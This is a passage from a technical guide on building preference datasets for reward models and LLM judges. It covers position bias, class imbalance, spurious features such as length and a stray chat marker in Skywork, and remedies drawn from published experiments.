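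The last step is to test each domain separately. For safety this means two figures, one for prompts where refusing is right and one for prompts where answering is right, because their average can hide opposite changes. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the average fell from 81% to 63% without the refusal check, even though one of the two figures improved by 25 points. If the budget allows, the developer can also retrain without each domain in turn, keeping the total number of pairs the same, and repeat each run with a different random seed to see how large a difference chance alone can produce.

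## Balancing the order of responses and the number of positive and negative labels

People use the term "label imbalance" for two different problems. In one dataset, the better response might come first in 70% of the pairs. In another, 70% of the answers might be labeled "correct". Whether either imbalance is harmful depends on the kind of model the developer wants to train.

### Models that score one response at a time

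Preference datasets often store the chosen response first in every pair. This looks like the most extreme imbalance possible, but it makes no difference to a standard reward model, which scores each response separately. Suppose a file lists two responses, a and b, with a label y that equals 1 if a is the chosen response and 0 if b is. The Bradley-Terry loss is

−y · log σ( r(a) − r(b) ) − (1 − y) · log σ( r(b) − r(a) )

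Swapping a with b and y with 1 − y only exchanges the two terms, so the loss stays the same.

Preference pairs always contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, because each pair has one of each. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, likewise describe the labels from head-to-head comparisons as inherently balanced. Adding a swapped copy of every pair doesn't help a standard reward model, because the copy is the same training example. One pass over the doubled file amounts to two passes over the original.

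If annotators tend to pick the response shown on the left, some labels will be wrong regardless of how the file orders the responses. Random placement on the screen at least stops this tendency from favouring one source of responses. An average preference near zero, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, suggests that the tendency is weak.

### Judges that read both responses

Some reward models take a prompt and two responses as a single input and select the better response, often after writing an analysis. The order of the responses is part of the input, so the model can learn from it.

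Suppose the first response wins 70% of the training pairs. A judge that ignored the text would minimize its loss by always giving the first response a probability of 70%, or log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A judge that uses the text can add this prior to the evidence from the responses. If the evidence in a new pair gives the first response log-odds of −0.5, it has a 38% chance of being better based on the text alone. Adding the prior gives 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35, and σ(0.35) = 0.59, so the judge gives the worse response a 59% chance of being better and picks it.

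If the responses swap places, the total is 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35, and the judge picks the better response with 79% probability. When the evidence is weaker than 0.85 in either direction, the judge picks the first response in both orders. A test set with the same imbalance would hide the problem, because a judge that always picked the first response would score 70% on it.

Real judges can depend on order even more than this. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges' accuracy in a benchmark's original order with their accuracy after every pair is reversed. On PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the judge RRM-7B scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, for an average of 52.7%, barely better than guessing. On a different benchmark, the judge RM-R1-7B scored 81.8% in one order and 69.9% in the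 other.

Unbalanced training pairs are only one possible cause of position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites earlier work that found that the attention mechanism of language models is biased towards earlier text. A judge may therefore still favour a position even after the order of responses in its training pairs is balanced.

### Random order, both orders, and tests

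The easiest remedy is to put each pair in a random order. With 10,000 pairs, the first response will usually win between 49% and 51% of the time, which supports a log-odds prior of at most 0.04 for either position. With only 100 pairs from a small domain, a 60–40 split is quite possible, and that supports a prior of 0.41. For small groups, it is safer to order the pairs so that the first response wins exactly half the time, or to include every pair in both orders.

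Including both orders of each pair is called swap augmentation. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a judge trained this way, with two rows per pair. At test time, the judge also processes each pair in both orders and averages the results to get the final probability.

The evidence on swap augmentation is mixed. In *JudgeLM* (2023), it raised the judge's consistency under a swap by 5.44%. In *OffsetBias* (2024), it raised accuracy on every benchmark but did not significantly improve agreement between verdicts in the two orders. One possible explanation is that balanced data removes the benefit of favouring one position but doesn't penalise inconsistent verdicts, since the loss treats each row separately.

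Two later methods do connect the rows for a pair's two orders. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with reinforcement learning on about 22,000 pairs and put both orders of each pair in the same batch. The judge earned a consistency reward only if it picked the better response both times. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a training algorithm that normally samples a group of verdicts on one input and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They drew half of each group from one order and half from the other, then compared each reward with both the average for its own order and the average for the whole group. The number of verdicts stays the same, so training takes no extra compute. Xu and colleagues caution that using only the whole-group average can make the judge worse.

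Exact balance may not matter much when there are many examples. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines a related problem, the order in which a judge's instructions list the possible scores. With ten judgments per item, scores from perfectly balanced orders agreed with human ratings about as well as scores from random orders, with no detectable difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. The experiment varied the order at test time, so it is only indirect evidence about training pairs.

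Whatever the training method, the developer should test the judge with each pair of responses in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines consistent accuracy as the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better response both times. A judge that guesses at random scores 25%, compared with 50% on ordinary accuracy, and one that always picks the same position scores 0%. On JudgeBench, the smaller judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained reached a consistent accuracy of 42.0%, up from 32.3% for the model it started from. For a standard reward model, ordinary and consistent accuracy are identical because each response gets the same score in either position.

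Counting how often the judge picks the same position in both orders also helps. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* reports rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the judges had to choose a winner. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%. Xu and colleagues found that judges give inconsistent verdicts more often on harder tasks, which the researchers interpret as guessing.

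Guesses should favour both positions about equally, whereas position bias favours one. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders in 795 cases, and in 794 of them it was the second position. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was the second in 68 of 106 cases. Earlier studies more often found a preference for the first position, so developers can't assume which position a judge will favour and correct for it in advance.

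### Labels on single answers and steps

Other reward models learn from absolute labels, such as "correct" or "incorrect", on single answers or steps. One label can be more common than the other.

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to check mathematical solutions one step at a time. The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict. To label the steps automatically, the researchers had a language model finish the solution 16 times from each point and counted how many attempts reached the right answer. Their simplest rule labels a step correct if at least one attempt succeeds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this rule labelled 70.2% of the steps correct, so the judge could earn a high reward by answering "correct" most of the time.

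Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded steps from the larger class at random until both classes were equal. This removed about 40% of the examples from the 70.2% dataset. To measure the benefit, they also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge without balancing. This experiment used a different rule, under which a step counts as correct if the success rate after it is high enough relative to the rate before it. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or accept the whole solution.

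| Source of problems | Solutions with an error: balanced | Solutions with an error: unbalanced | Correct solutions: balanced | Correct solutions: unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.5% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 62.6% | 41.6% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2% | 29.8% | 48.2% | 65.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 49.6% |

Without balancing, the judge found far fewer errors in all four sets and accepted more of the correct solutions in three of them. The overall score, which averages the harmonic means of the two accuracies, fell from 60.5 to 47.9. It fell by similar amounts with labels from the other two rules the researchers tried.

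These are large drops for what may have been a mild imbalance. Xiong and colleagues give an example in which 56.5% of steps are correct under the second rule, although that figure comes from the smaller model and a stricter threshold. Reinforcement learning probably made the bias worse. For each step, the algorithm samples four verdicts and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all four verdicts are "correct", their rewards don't differ and the algorithm learns nothing, even when the step is wrong. The researchers observed that the bias grew during training and eventually made training unstable.

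Developers can also balance the classes without discarding anything. *TIM-PRM* (2025) multiplies the loss on every solution that contains an error by a weight greater than 1. The steps themselves remain unbalanced, because a solution with one wrong step still contains many correct ones. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), on a recommendation system for the shopping app Taobao, describes a third approach, which keeps rare labels from earlier rounds of annotation and removes mostly older examples of the common ones. It reports that the system's judges became more accurate on the rare classes, but gives no figures.

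Plain accuracy is a poor test when the classes are unequal. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a safety rule:

| Judge | Violations caught | Harmless responses passed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| B | 57% | 92% | 90% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns. A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than A's or B's, but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because they want to compare how often different language models break the rules. A developer who worries more about false alarms might prefer B, which raises 69, compared with 133 for A.

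### When rebalancing distorts the score

Training a judge on equal numbers of positive and negative labels can improve its verdicts, but it also changes what its probabilities mean. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that in models built from decision trees, the predicted probabilities matched the real frequencies less well as oversampling of the rare class increased.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, argue that developers should not rebalance at all when annotators have the option to reject every response. In their model, an annotator chooses response i with probability

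exp(Rᵢ) / ( 1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ) ), where the sum runs over all the responses on offer

The 1 in the denominator represents the option to reject every response, which has a score of zero. A response with a positive score is therefore more likely to be chosen than rejected when it is the only response offered. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores have no such zero point.

Rebalancing moves the zero point. Let Q(i) be the real share of cases in which annotators chose option i, H(i) its share after resampling, and option 0 the rejection of all responses. Rho and Lee draw on a 1977 result by Charles Manski and Steven Lerman about choice-based sampling, in which the chance that a case enters the dataset depends on what the person chose. The score that the model learns is then

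R′ᵢ = Rᵢ + log( H(i)/Q(i) ) − log( H(0)/Q(0) )

Suppose annotators see two responses at a time, reject both in 60% of cases, choose the first in 20%, and choose the second in 20%. Resampling the data to make these three outcomes equally common raises every score by log(0.333/0.2) − log(0.333/0.6), or 1.10. A response with a true score of −0.5, which annotators would usually reject, then scores 0.6 and looks acceptable. The ranking of the two responses doesn't change, since both scores rise by the same amount.

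The zero point matters to Rho and Lee because they use it to decide whether a response is good enough to send. In their simulation with film reviews, picking the highest-scoring of 32 responses let through 210 unacceptable ones over 1,000 prompts. Sampling in two rounds of 16 with stricter thresholds cut this to 63. The thresholds for different numbers of samples lay between 0.26 and 0.75, so an error of 1.10 would be serious. If annotators reject most responses, Rho and Lee recommend improving the language model that writes them and keeping the rejections in the data.

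This advice is compatible with the STEPWISER result. In STEPWISER, the share of correct steps depends on the labelling rule, so there is no natural share to preserve, and only the verdict matters. But when people can reject all the responses, the share of rejections measures how often they find none acceptable. Developers should balance the classes when they need only a verdict, and keep the natural shares when they will read the score as a probability or compare it with a fixed threshold.

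A developer who needs both can balance the data and correct the scores afterwards. If 70.2% of steps are correct but the training data has equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, the model's log-odds will be 0.86 too low, and a step with an 80% chance of being correct will get a score of 63%. Adding 0.86 to the log-odds corrects this, at least for a model that has otherwise learned accurate probabilities.

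### Responses that appear in many pairs

Order imbalance does not affect a standard reward model, but the model can still train on some responses too often. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from their rankings, the eight pairs containing any one response from a ranking of nine were spread across different batches. A single pass over the data could therefore update the network on the same response eight times. Because their reward models already tended to overfit after one pass, they attribute the overfitting they saw to this repetition. The best response in a ranking is also the chosen one in all eight of its pairs, which probably makes it easy for the model to memorise as a good text without comparing it with anything.

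Keeping a prompt's pairs together removes the repetition. The network scores each of the nine responses once, all 36 margins follow from those scores, and the average of the 36 losses produces one update. This takes much less computation than processing 36 separate pairs, and both accuracy and loss on held-out data improved considerably. As Lambert explains, averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

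Sometimes the responses to one prompt don't all fit in a batch. *Cheems* (2025), which describes a Chinese reward model, moved the excess responses to later batches. This lost the comparisons between responses in different batches, but no response appeared in more than one batch.

Grouping saves less computation for a judge that reads both responses, since every pair is a separate input. The same repetition can arise without rankings, for example when a dataset pairs one reference answer with many rejected responses. Those pairs should stay in the same batch and should not be split between the training and test sets, so that the reward model can't score well on the test by recognising the reference answer.

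## Keeping chosen and rejected responses alike in everything but quality

A feature imbalance is a systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses in something other than quality, such as length, format, vocabulary or origin.

If the chosen response is longer in 6,500 of 10,000 pairs, a reward model that uses only length is right 65% of the time and learns to score the longer response ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 higher.

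Since only differences within a pair count, a developer can measure an imbalance by taking the pairs in which only one response has the feature and counting how often that response was chosen. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A response that was the only one in its pair formatted as a list was chosen 65.5% of the time, almost the same figure as in the example. For technical jargon the figure was 54.4%, which supports a weight of just 0.18.

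### Where the differences come from

Annotators' tastes are one source of imbalance between chosen and rejected responses. If people like lists, or take length as a sign of effort, their labels favour these features even when the content is no better. Labels based on upvotes have the same problem. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the longer response was preferred in three datasets. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open questions, and 59.6% in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided the label.

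The figure was highest, at 63.1%, in RLCD, a dataset made without annotators. A language model wrote both responses, and the instructions it received for each one determined the label. The prompt for the rejected response might ask it to be unhelpful. A model given that instruction presumably writes less, so length becomes a clue to which instruction it received.

Imbalance also arises when a large model writes every chosen response and a small model writes every rejected one. This saves the cost of annotation, but the large model's usual phrases, headings and length then predict the label almost as well as quality does. The reward model can lower its loss by recognising which model wrote a response. Reinforcement learning may then train the language model to copy the large model's phrases without matching its accuracy.

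Synthetic errors can introduce other clues to which response was rejected. Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset for training reward models on code, contains programs into which a language model has deliberately inserted bugs. If the model also writes a comment about the bug, the comment reveals that the program is the rejected one. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's makers removed such comments.

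### A stray marker in the Skywork dataset

Chen and colleagues found a much cruder leak while preparing data for RM-R1, a family of reward models that write an analysis before choosing a response. They wanted to use the popular Skywork dataset, which its makers had already filtered for reliability.

One of its sources, magpie_ultra, supplies about 30% of the pairs, mainly in mathematics and code. The rejected responses in magpie_ultra consistently contained a marker that chat software uses to open a new turn, and the chosen responses did not. The chosen responses were typically a single turn, while the rejected ones ran over several. Presumably the model that wrote the rejected responses had failed to stop and invented the rest of the conversation.

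A reward model can rank all of these pairs correctly by detecting a single token, and once the margins are large, the pairs have almost no further effect on training. Penalizing the marker does little harm in itself, because a good response should not contain it, but nearly a third of the dataset then teaches the model almost nothing about judging mathematics and code.

Chen and colleagues excluded the whole source. This left 54,146 Skywork pairs, which they combined with 8,000 pairs on code and 10,000 on step-by-step mathematics. Deleting only the marker would have kept more data but would not have removed the difference in the number of turns.

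Counts over a whole dataset can miss a leak like this. Responses that run over several turns are probably longer, so in magpie_ultra length would tend to predict rejection. In the other sources length may predict the opposite, and the two effects could largely cancel in the average. Counting each feature separately for every source is therefore safer. A developer can also train a simple classifier to predict the label from the words in the two responses, without the prompt. If it does well, the words it relies on most will often reveal the leak.

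### Two routes to a spurious weight

Real reward models can use quality as well as length, so the weight they give to length may be far from 0.62. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out what determines that weight. They analyse DPO for a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, and show that reward-model training is a special case. They call a feature spurious if changing it without changing quality would not affect people's preferences.

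Take the simplest case, with one quality feature and one spurious feature, say length. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's value from the chosen one's. Let m_q and m_s be the average differences in quality and length, v_q and v_s the averages of the squared differences, and c the average product of the two differences. If margins are small, the loss is lowest when the weight on length is

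w_s = 2 · ( v_q · m_s − c · m_q ) / ( v_q · v_s − c² )

The term with m_s is the mean spurious bias, which arises when chosen responses are longer on average. It acts from the first training step. Every margin is then zero, so every pair counts equally and the weight on length moves in proportion to m_s.

The term with c represents leakage, where some of the weight that belongs to quality ends up on length if the two tend to go together. This can happen even when chosen responses are not longer on average than rejected ones. With v_q = v_s = 1, c = 0.5, m_q = 0.2 and m_s = 0, the formula gives −0.27, a penalty for length.

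Moya and colleagues prove that if either m_s or c is nonzero, the weight on the spurious feature is generally nonzero too. The exception is when the two terms cancel exactly, which happens in only a mathematically negligible share of all possible datasets.

More data from the same source does not help, because the formula contains only averages, and a larger sample estimates the same averages more precisely. Moya and colleagues divide the error in use into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other depends on the spurious weight and on how much the relation between the feature and quality has changed since training, and adding pairs does not reduce it. If that relation hasn't changed, the spurious weight does no harm.

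In a simulation, a small neural network's accuracy levelled off at about 25% on test pairs in which the spurious features pointed to the wrong response, even with training sets of up to 128,000 pairs.

### When the two terms cancel

The exception matters more than it appears to in the theorem, because good annotation leads to it. The algebra below uses Moya and colleagues' formula but is not theirs.

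Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model on quality alone, with a true weight of w. For small margins, they choose a response with a quality advantage of d with probability ½ + w·d/4. Averaging over the pairs gives

m_q = w · v_q / 2 and m_s = w · c / 2

Substituting these into the formula makes the numerator v_q · w · c / 2 − c · w · v_q / 2, which is zero, so the model gives length no weight. Chosen responses may still be longer on average, but only by as much as their higher quality predicts.

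The result holds for large margins too. The expected loss on any pair is lowest when the model's predicted preference probability equals the true one. A model that scores quality alone, with the right weight, achieves this on every pair, so adding length cannot lower the expected loss.

The argument holds only if the model can represent quality fully and if quality and length vary separately in the data, since otherwise the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them. A reward model therefore relies on a feature when the feature helps predict the label beyond what the model captures of quality. This happens if annotators like the feature for its own sake, or if the model captures quality poorly and the feature is a sign of quality that is easier to detect.

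Most of the experiments by Moya and colleagues fit this account. In one, they used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter language model to choose between hotels. The labels depended only on relevant attributes such as price, distance and star rating, so no annotator's taste was involved. In the training data, better hotels also had larger lobbies, newer buildings and more employees. The model was right 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% when these extra attributes no longer tracked quality, and 64% when they favored the worse hotel. Lobby size was probably an easier clue than a combination of price, distance and rating.

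In their simulation of a linear reward model, the true weight on the spurious feature was zero, but the feature never changed without a quality feature changing too. The model still gave it some weight, and more data did not remove that weight. In another run, annotators judged by quality alone and the two kinds of feature could vary separately. The spurious weight rose early in training and then drifted down, but was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps.

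One of their results is harder to explain. Accuracy settled just below 50% when the spurious features changed sign, even though annotators again judged by quality alone. The simulation limited the total size of the weights, which can push some weight onto features correlated with quality, but that alone would probably not bring accuracy below chance.

This suggests that feature imbalance does the most damage where the reward model is worst at judging quality, for example where it can't detect factual errors or bugs. The claim about more data also needs qualifying, because the theory treats the model's features as fixed, whereas a neural network can learn to judge quality better. In the WorldPM experiment, accuracy on pairs with a shorter chosen response kept rising as training continued.

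### Testing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how strongly real reward models rely on particular features by comparing responses that differed mainly in one feature. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that both responses had been through the same rewriter. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

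Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They disagreed in more than 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness, but in about 13% for structure.

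The human majority is a noisy standard because annotators often disagreed, especially about length. The researchers also labelled the vagueness pairs themselves, since these required expert knowledge. But noise in the majority vote can't easily explain why the models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did.

The jargon result also shows that a reward model can misjudge a feature without favouring it. The reward models scored the version with jargon higher about half the time, so on average they neither rewarded nor penalised jargon, although people clearly disliked it. This could happen if the training set has few pairs in which a response loses because of its jargon, even if the labels are only slightly imbalanced.

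Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to imbalances in the Skywork data, on which all four were trained. Their evidence is correlational, and the same data contains the stray marker.

They then tried to correct the models with counterfactual pairs. They selected training pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and left the chosen response unchanged. Between 500 and 1,000 pairs were enough to fine-tune a reward model against one feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

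| Feature | How often the model prefers it | Conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. However, only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were large enough to rule out chance. A single model trained on 1,500 counterfactual pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness improved on all three but lost about 0.9 points on RewardBench.

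For structure and sycophancy, conflict rose slightly, though this could be chance. The models had not favoured these features more than people did, so there was no excess to remove. Overcorrection is likely because every new pair has the feature in the rejected response, which teaches the reward model to treat it as a sign of a bad response. A developer who wants the model to ignore a feature could add it to the chosen response in half of the new pairs. Before creating any, it is worth checking that the model favours the feature more than people do.

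### Balancing length

Researchers have tried to balance length for longer than any other feature. Singhal and colleagues' 2023 experiments show clearly how balancing can fail, although they used 7-billion-parameter models that are now obsolete.

The researchers first trained ordinary reward models on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD. WebGPT had the mildest length imbalance of the three, but score and length still had a correlation of 0.72 among eight responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning on WebGPT then raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens (pieces of words). When the researchers compared responses of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on RLCD.

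To balance a dataset, Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, in steps of 10 tokens. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, for example, they randomly discarded pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. On RLCD this must have removed at least a quarter of the data.

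They also tried two other changes to the training data. The first, random pairing, added pairs in which the worse response came from a different prompt. The second kept only pairs for which an earlier reward model had produced low margins.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy | WebGPT: correlation with length | Stack Exchange: accuracy | Stack Exchange: correlation with length | RLCD: accuracy | RLCD: correlation with length |
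|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| With random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80.0% | 0.43 |
| Low-margin pairs only | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack Exchange but barely changed it on RLCD. It lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Some loss is expected, because a model that ignores length can't benefit from a length imbalance in the test pairs. But on WebGPT the balanced model was hardly better than guessing.

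After reinforcement learning with the balanced Stack Exchange reward model, the policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before. Simulated annotators preferred them to responses from a policy trained with the ordinary reward model 57% of the time. On RLCD, the policy trained with the balanced reward model won only 44% of the time.

It is not certain why the correlation survived on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs and that their most confident predictions closely followed length. They conclude that a small set of easy pairs may dominate training. Alternatively, balancing the count may leave other clues in place. If helpful responses contain more facts or friendly phrases than unhelpful ones, the reward model can learn to score responses by how many they contain, and longer responses usually contain more.

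### When length and structure are part of quality

Extra length or formatting can make a response better. A recipe that leaves out the oven temperature is shorter and worse, and a list is often the clearest way to present instructions. Balancing the data so that longer responses win half the time is therefore right only if quality explains none of their extra wins.

Manski and Lerman's result on choice-based sampling shows what happens otherwise. In the example with 65% longer winners, balancing keeps 3,500 of the 6,500 pairs in which the longer response won. This lowers the longer response's log-odds of winning by 0.62 in every pair. If annotators had judged by quality alone, and the longer response was better more often, a model that measures quality correctly would learn to subtract 0.62 from the longer response's score. If longer responses won more often partly because annotators liked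 length and partly because the responses were better, the penalty would be smaller, but length would still count against a response.

The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack Exchange fit this prediction, as do the short responses on Stack Exchange. Simulated annotators preferred those short responses, so a modest length penalty may sometimes help, perhaps by offsetting a tendency to ramble.

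Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting responses to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD, about the same as with the trained reward models (58%, 58% and 63%). Training for length must have changed more than length, because choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out mere repetition and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

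A developer can test whether a feature is part of quality by changing only that feature and asking people which version they prefer. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people liked the structured versions about as much as the reward models did. Structure was therefore not spurious on those prompts by Moya and colleagues' definition, although a developer may still decide that users see too many lists. People mostly disliked the extra length, but GPT-4o was told to make the response longer and change nothing else, so the result is evidence against padding rather than against longer answers that contain more information.

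### Changing the pairs or their weights

A developer can draw both responses from the same model instead of discarding pairs. That model's habits then appear in both responses and can't predict the label. If the dataset needs several models, each should supply chosen and rejected responses about equally often. Annotators' tastes can still affect the labels, since two samples from one model can differ in length and format. This approach also requires new responses and labels. The responses will tend to be closer in quality, which means more ties and doubtful labels.

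Random pairing takes little effort because it reuses existing responses. Singhal and colleagues paired the rejected response to one prompt with the chosen response to a different prompt, and labelled the originally rejected response as chosen because it at least addresses the request, while the other is off-topic. In the added pairs, features common to chosen responses, such as length or the absence of a marker, appear on the rejected side. The original and added pairs therefore push the reward model's weight on these features in opposite directions.

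Adding pairs with off-topic responses was the only change in the table that reduced the correlation with length without lowering accuracy on any dataset. The effect on reinforcement learning was less consistent. Compared with those produced using the ordinary reward model, responses were much shorter on WebGPT but longer on RLCD, and they won 58% of comparisons on Stack Exchange but only 44% on RLCD. Off-topic responses are easy to spot, so the added pairs can't help a reward model distinguish a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

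Tianqi Liu and colleagues develop the same idea in RRM, a method for robust reward-model training published in 2025. As Moya and colleagues describe it, RRM adds pairs without targeting any particular feature, including neutral pairs with soft labels. A neutral pair might consist of two responses to other prompts. Neither answers the request, so neither should be preferred for its length or polish. Moya and colleagues propose a related remedy for DPO, which is to train on ties with random labels.

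Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep the pairs as they are and change how much weight each one gets in training. They train a reward model on Skywork, then sample many slightly different versions of its weights. For each version, they record the loss on every training pair and on groups of benchmark pairs. If the loss on a training pair tends to rise and fall with the loss on a benchmark group, giving that pair more weight should improve the model on that group. They use these relationships to calculate a weight for every training pair, then train the reward model again.

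Their groups came from RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. They asked for better results where style favours the wrong answer and worse results where it favours the right one. With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy changed as follows:

| Test pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
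| Style favours the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The 14.2-point gain nearly equals the 14.0-point loss, and accuracy on pairs with matched style fell slightly. The new weights evidently reduced the model's reliance on style but did not make it better at judging content. The targets came from the same benchmark as the main test. On RewardBench 2, a more independent check, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A finer set of targets, split by subject area, raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3.

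Patterning gives each pair its own weight, so a developer can investigate side effects. When accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that the model should answer, the researchers traced most of the problem to a small class of training pairs. The weights also worked for models from the same family with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly for a model from another family, so a developer may not need to recalculate them for every model.

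| Remedy | Main cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing by subsampling | Discarded pairs | Can create a penalty for real quality |
| Both responses from the same models | New responses and labels | More close pairs |
| Counterfactual pairs | Rewriting hundreds of responses for each feature | Can overcorrect |
| Random pairing or RRM | Longer training | Many of the added pairs are too easy |
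| Patterning | Sampling and a second training run | Lower accuracy where style favours the right answer |

No experiment compares all of these methods on the same data, so the choice depends mainly on where the imbalance comes from. Leaks such as the stray marker are unrelated to quality, so the developer should remove them or the pairs that contain them. If the imbalance comes from the models that wrote the responses, drawing both responses from the same models addresses the cause. Counterfactual pairs suit a feature that people dislike but the reward model does not penalize, such as jargon. Subsampling is best for features clearly unrelated to quality. For length, removing only part of the surplus is safer.

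Features overlap, so correcting an imbalance in one can change the balance of another. For instance, discarding pairs with a longer chosen response probably also discards many in which the chosen response is a list. The developer should count all the features again after each change.

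## What to do with tied pairs

Annotators can't always say which of two responses is better. The standard Bradley-Terry loss needs a chosen and a rejected response, so a developer has to decide what to do with tied pairs before training. The best choice depends on how the tie arose, because a tie doesn't always mean the responses are equally good.

### How ties arise

In the simplest case, one annotator reads two responses and judges them equal, as with two short answers that both name Canberra as the capital of Australia. But labelling forms often use the same option for doubt. The scale in *Beyond Binary Preferences* has one middle grade for pairs that an annotator finds about equal or can't decide on. Someone who doesn't know Rust might choose the middle grade for two Rust programs even though only one of them compiles.

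Averaging several votes can also produce a tie. If one annotator rates response A two grades better and another rates response B two grades better, the average is zero, although neither thought the responses were equal. A margin of zero correctly predicts the average rating but hides the disagreement. Annotators could easily split this way over the terse and casual definitions of "armed robbery" if the prompt doesn't mention who the reader is.

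Annotators also mark two bad responses as tied. If both responses name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the tie is an accurate comparison. But the reward model can't learn from this pair that Sydney is wrong, because only differences within a pair affect the loss. It could learn this from two new pairs, each with a correct answer as chosen and one of the old answers as rejected.

It helps if the labelling form separates these cases. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) used language models as judges in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* and offered "Neither" and "Both" as separate answers. In Rho and Lee's model, annotators can reject every response, and the model learns from these rejections which scores are too low to be acceptable.

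Many datasets don't let annotators mark a tie, so tied pairs are hidden among the ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of two replies about an outdoor running routine, with a margin of almost zero between them. They assume in their theory that annotators who see no difference pick a winner at random.

### Dropping ties or labelling them 0.5

A developer can drop tied pairs, give them a soft label of 0.5, or use a preference model that allows ties. Some researchers also construct ties for the reward model to learn from.

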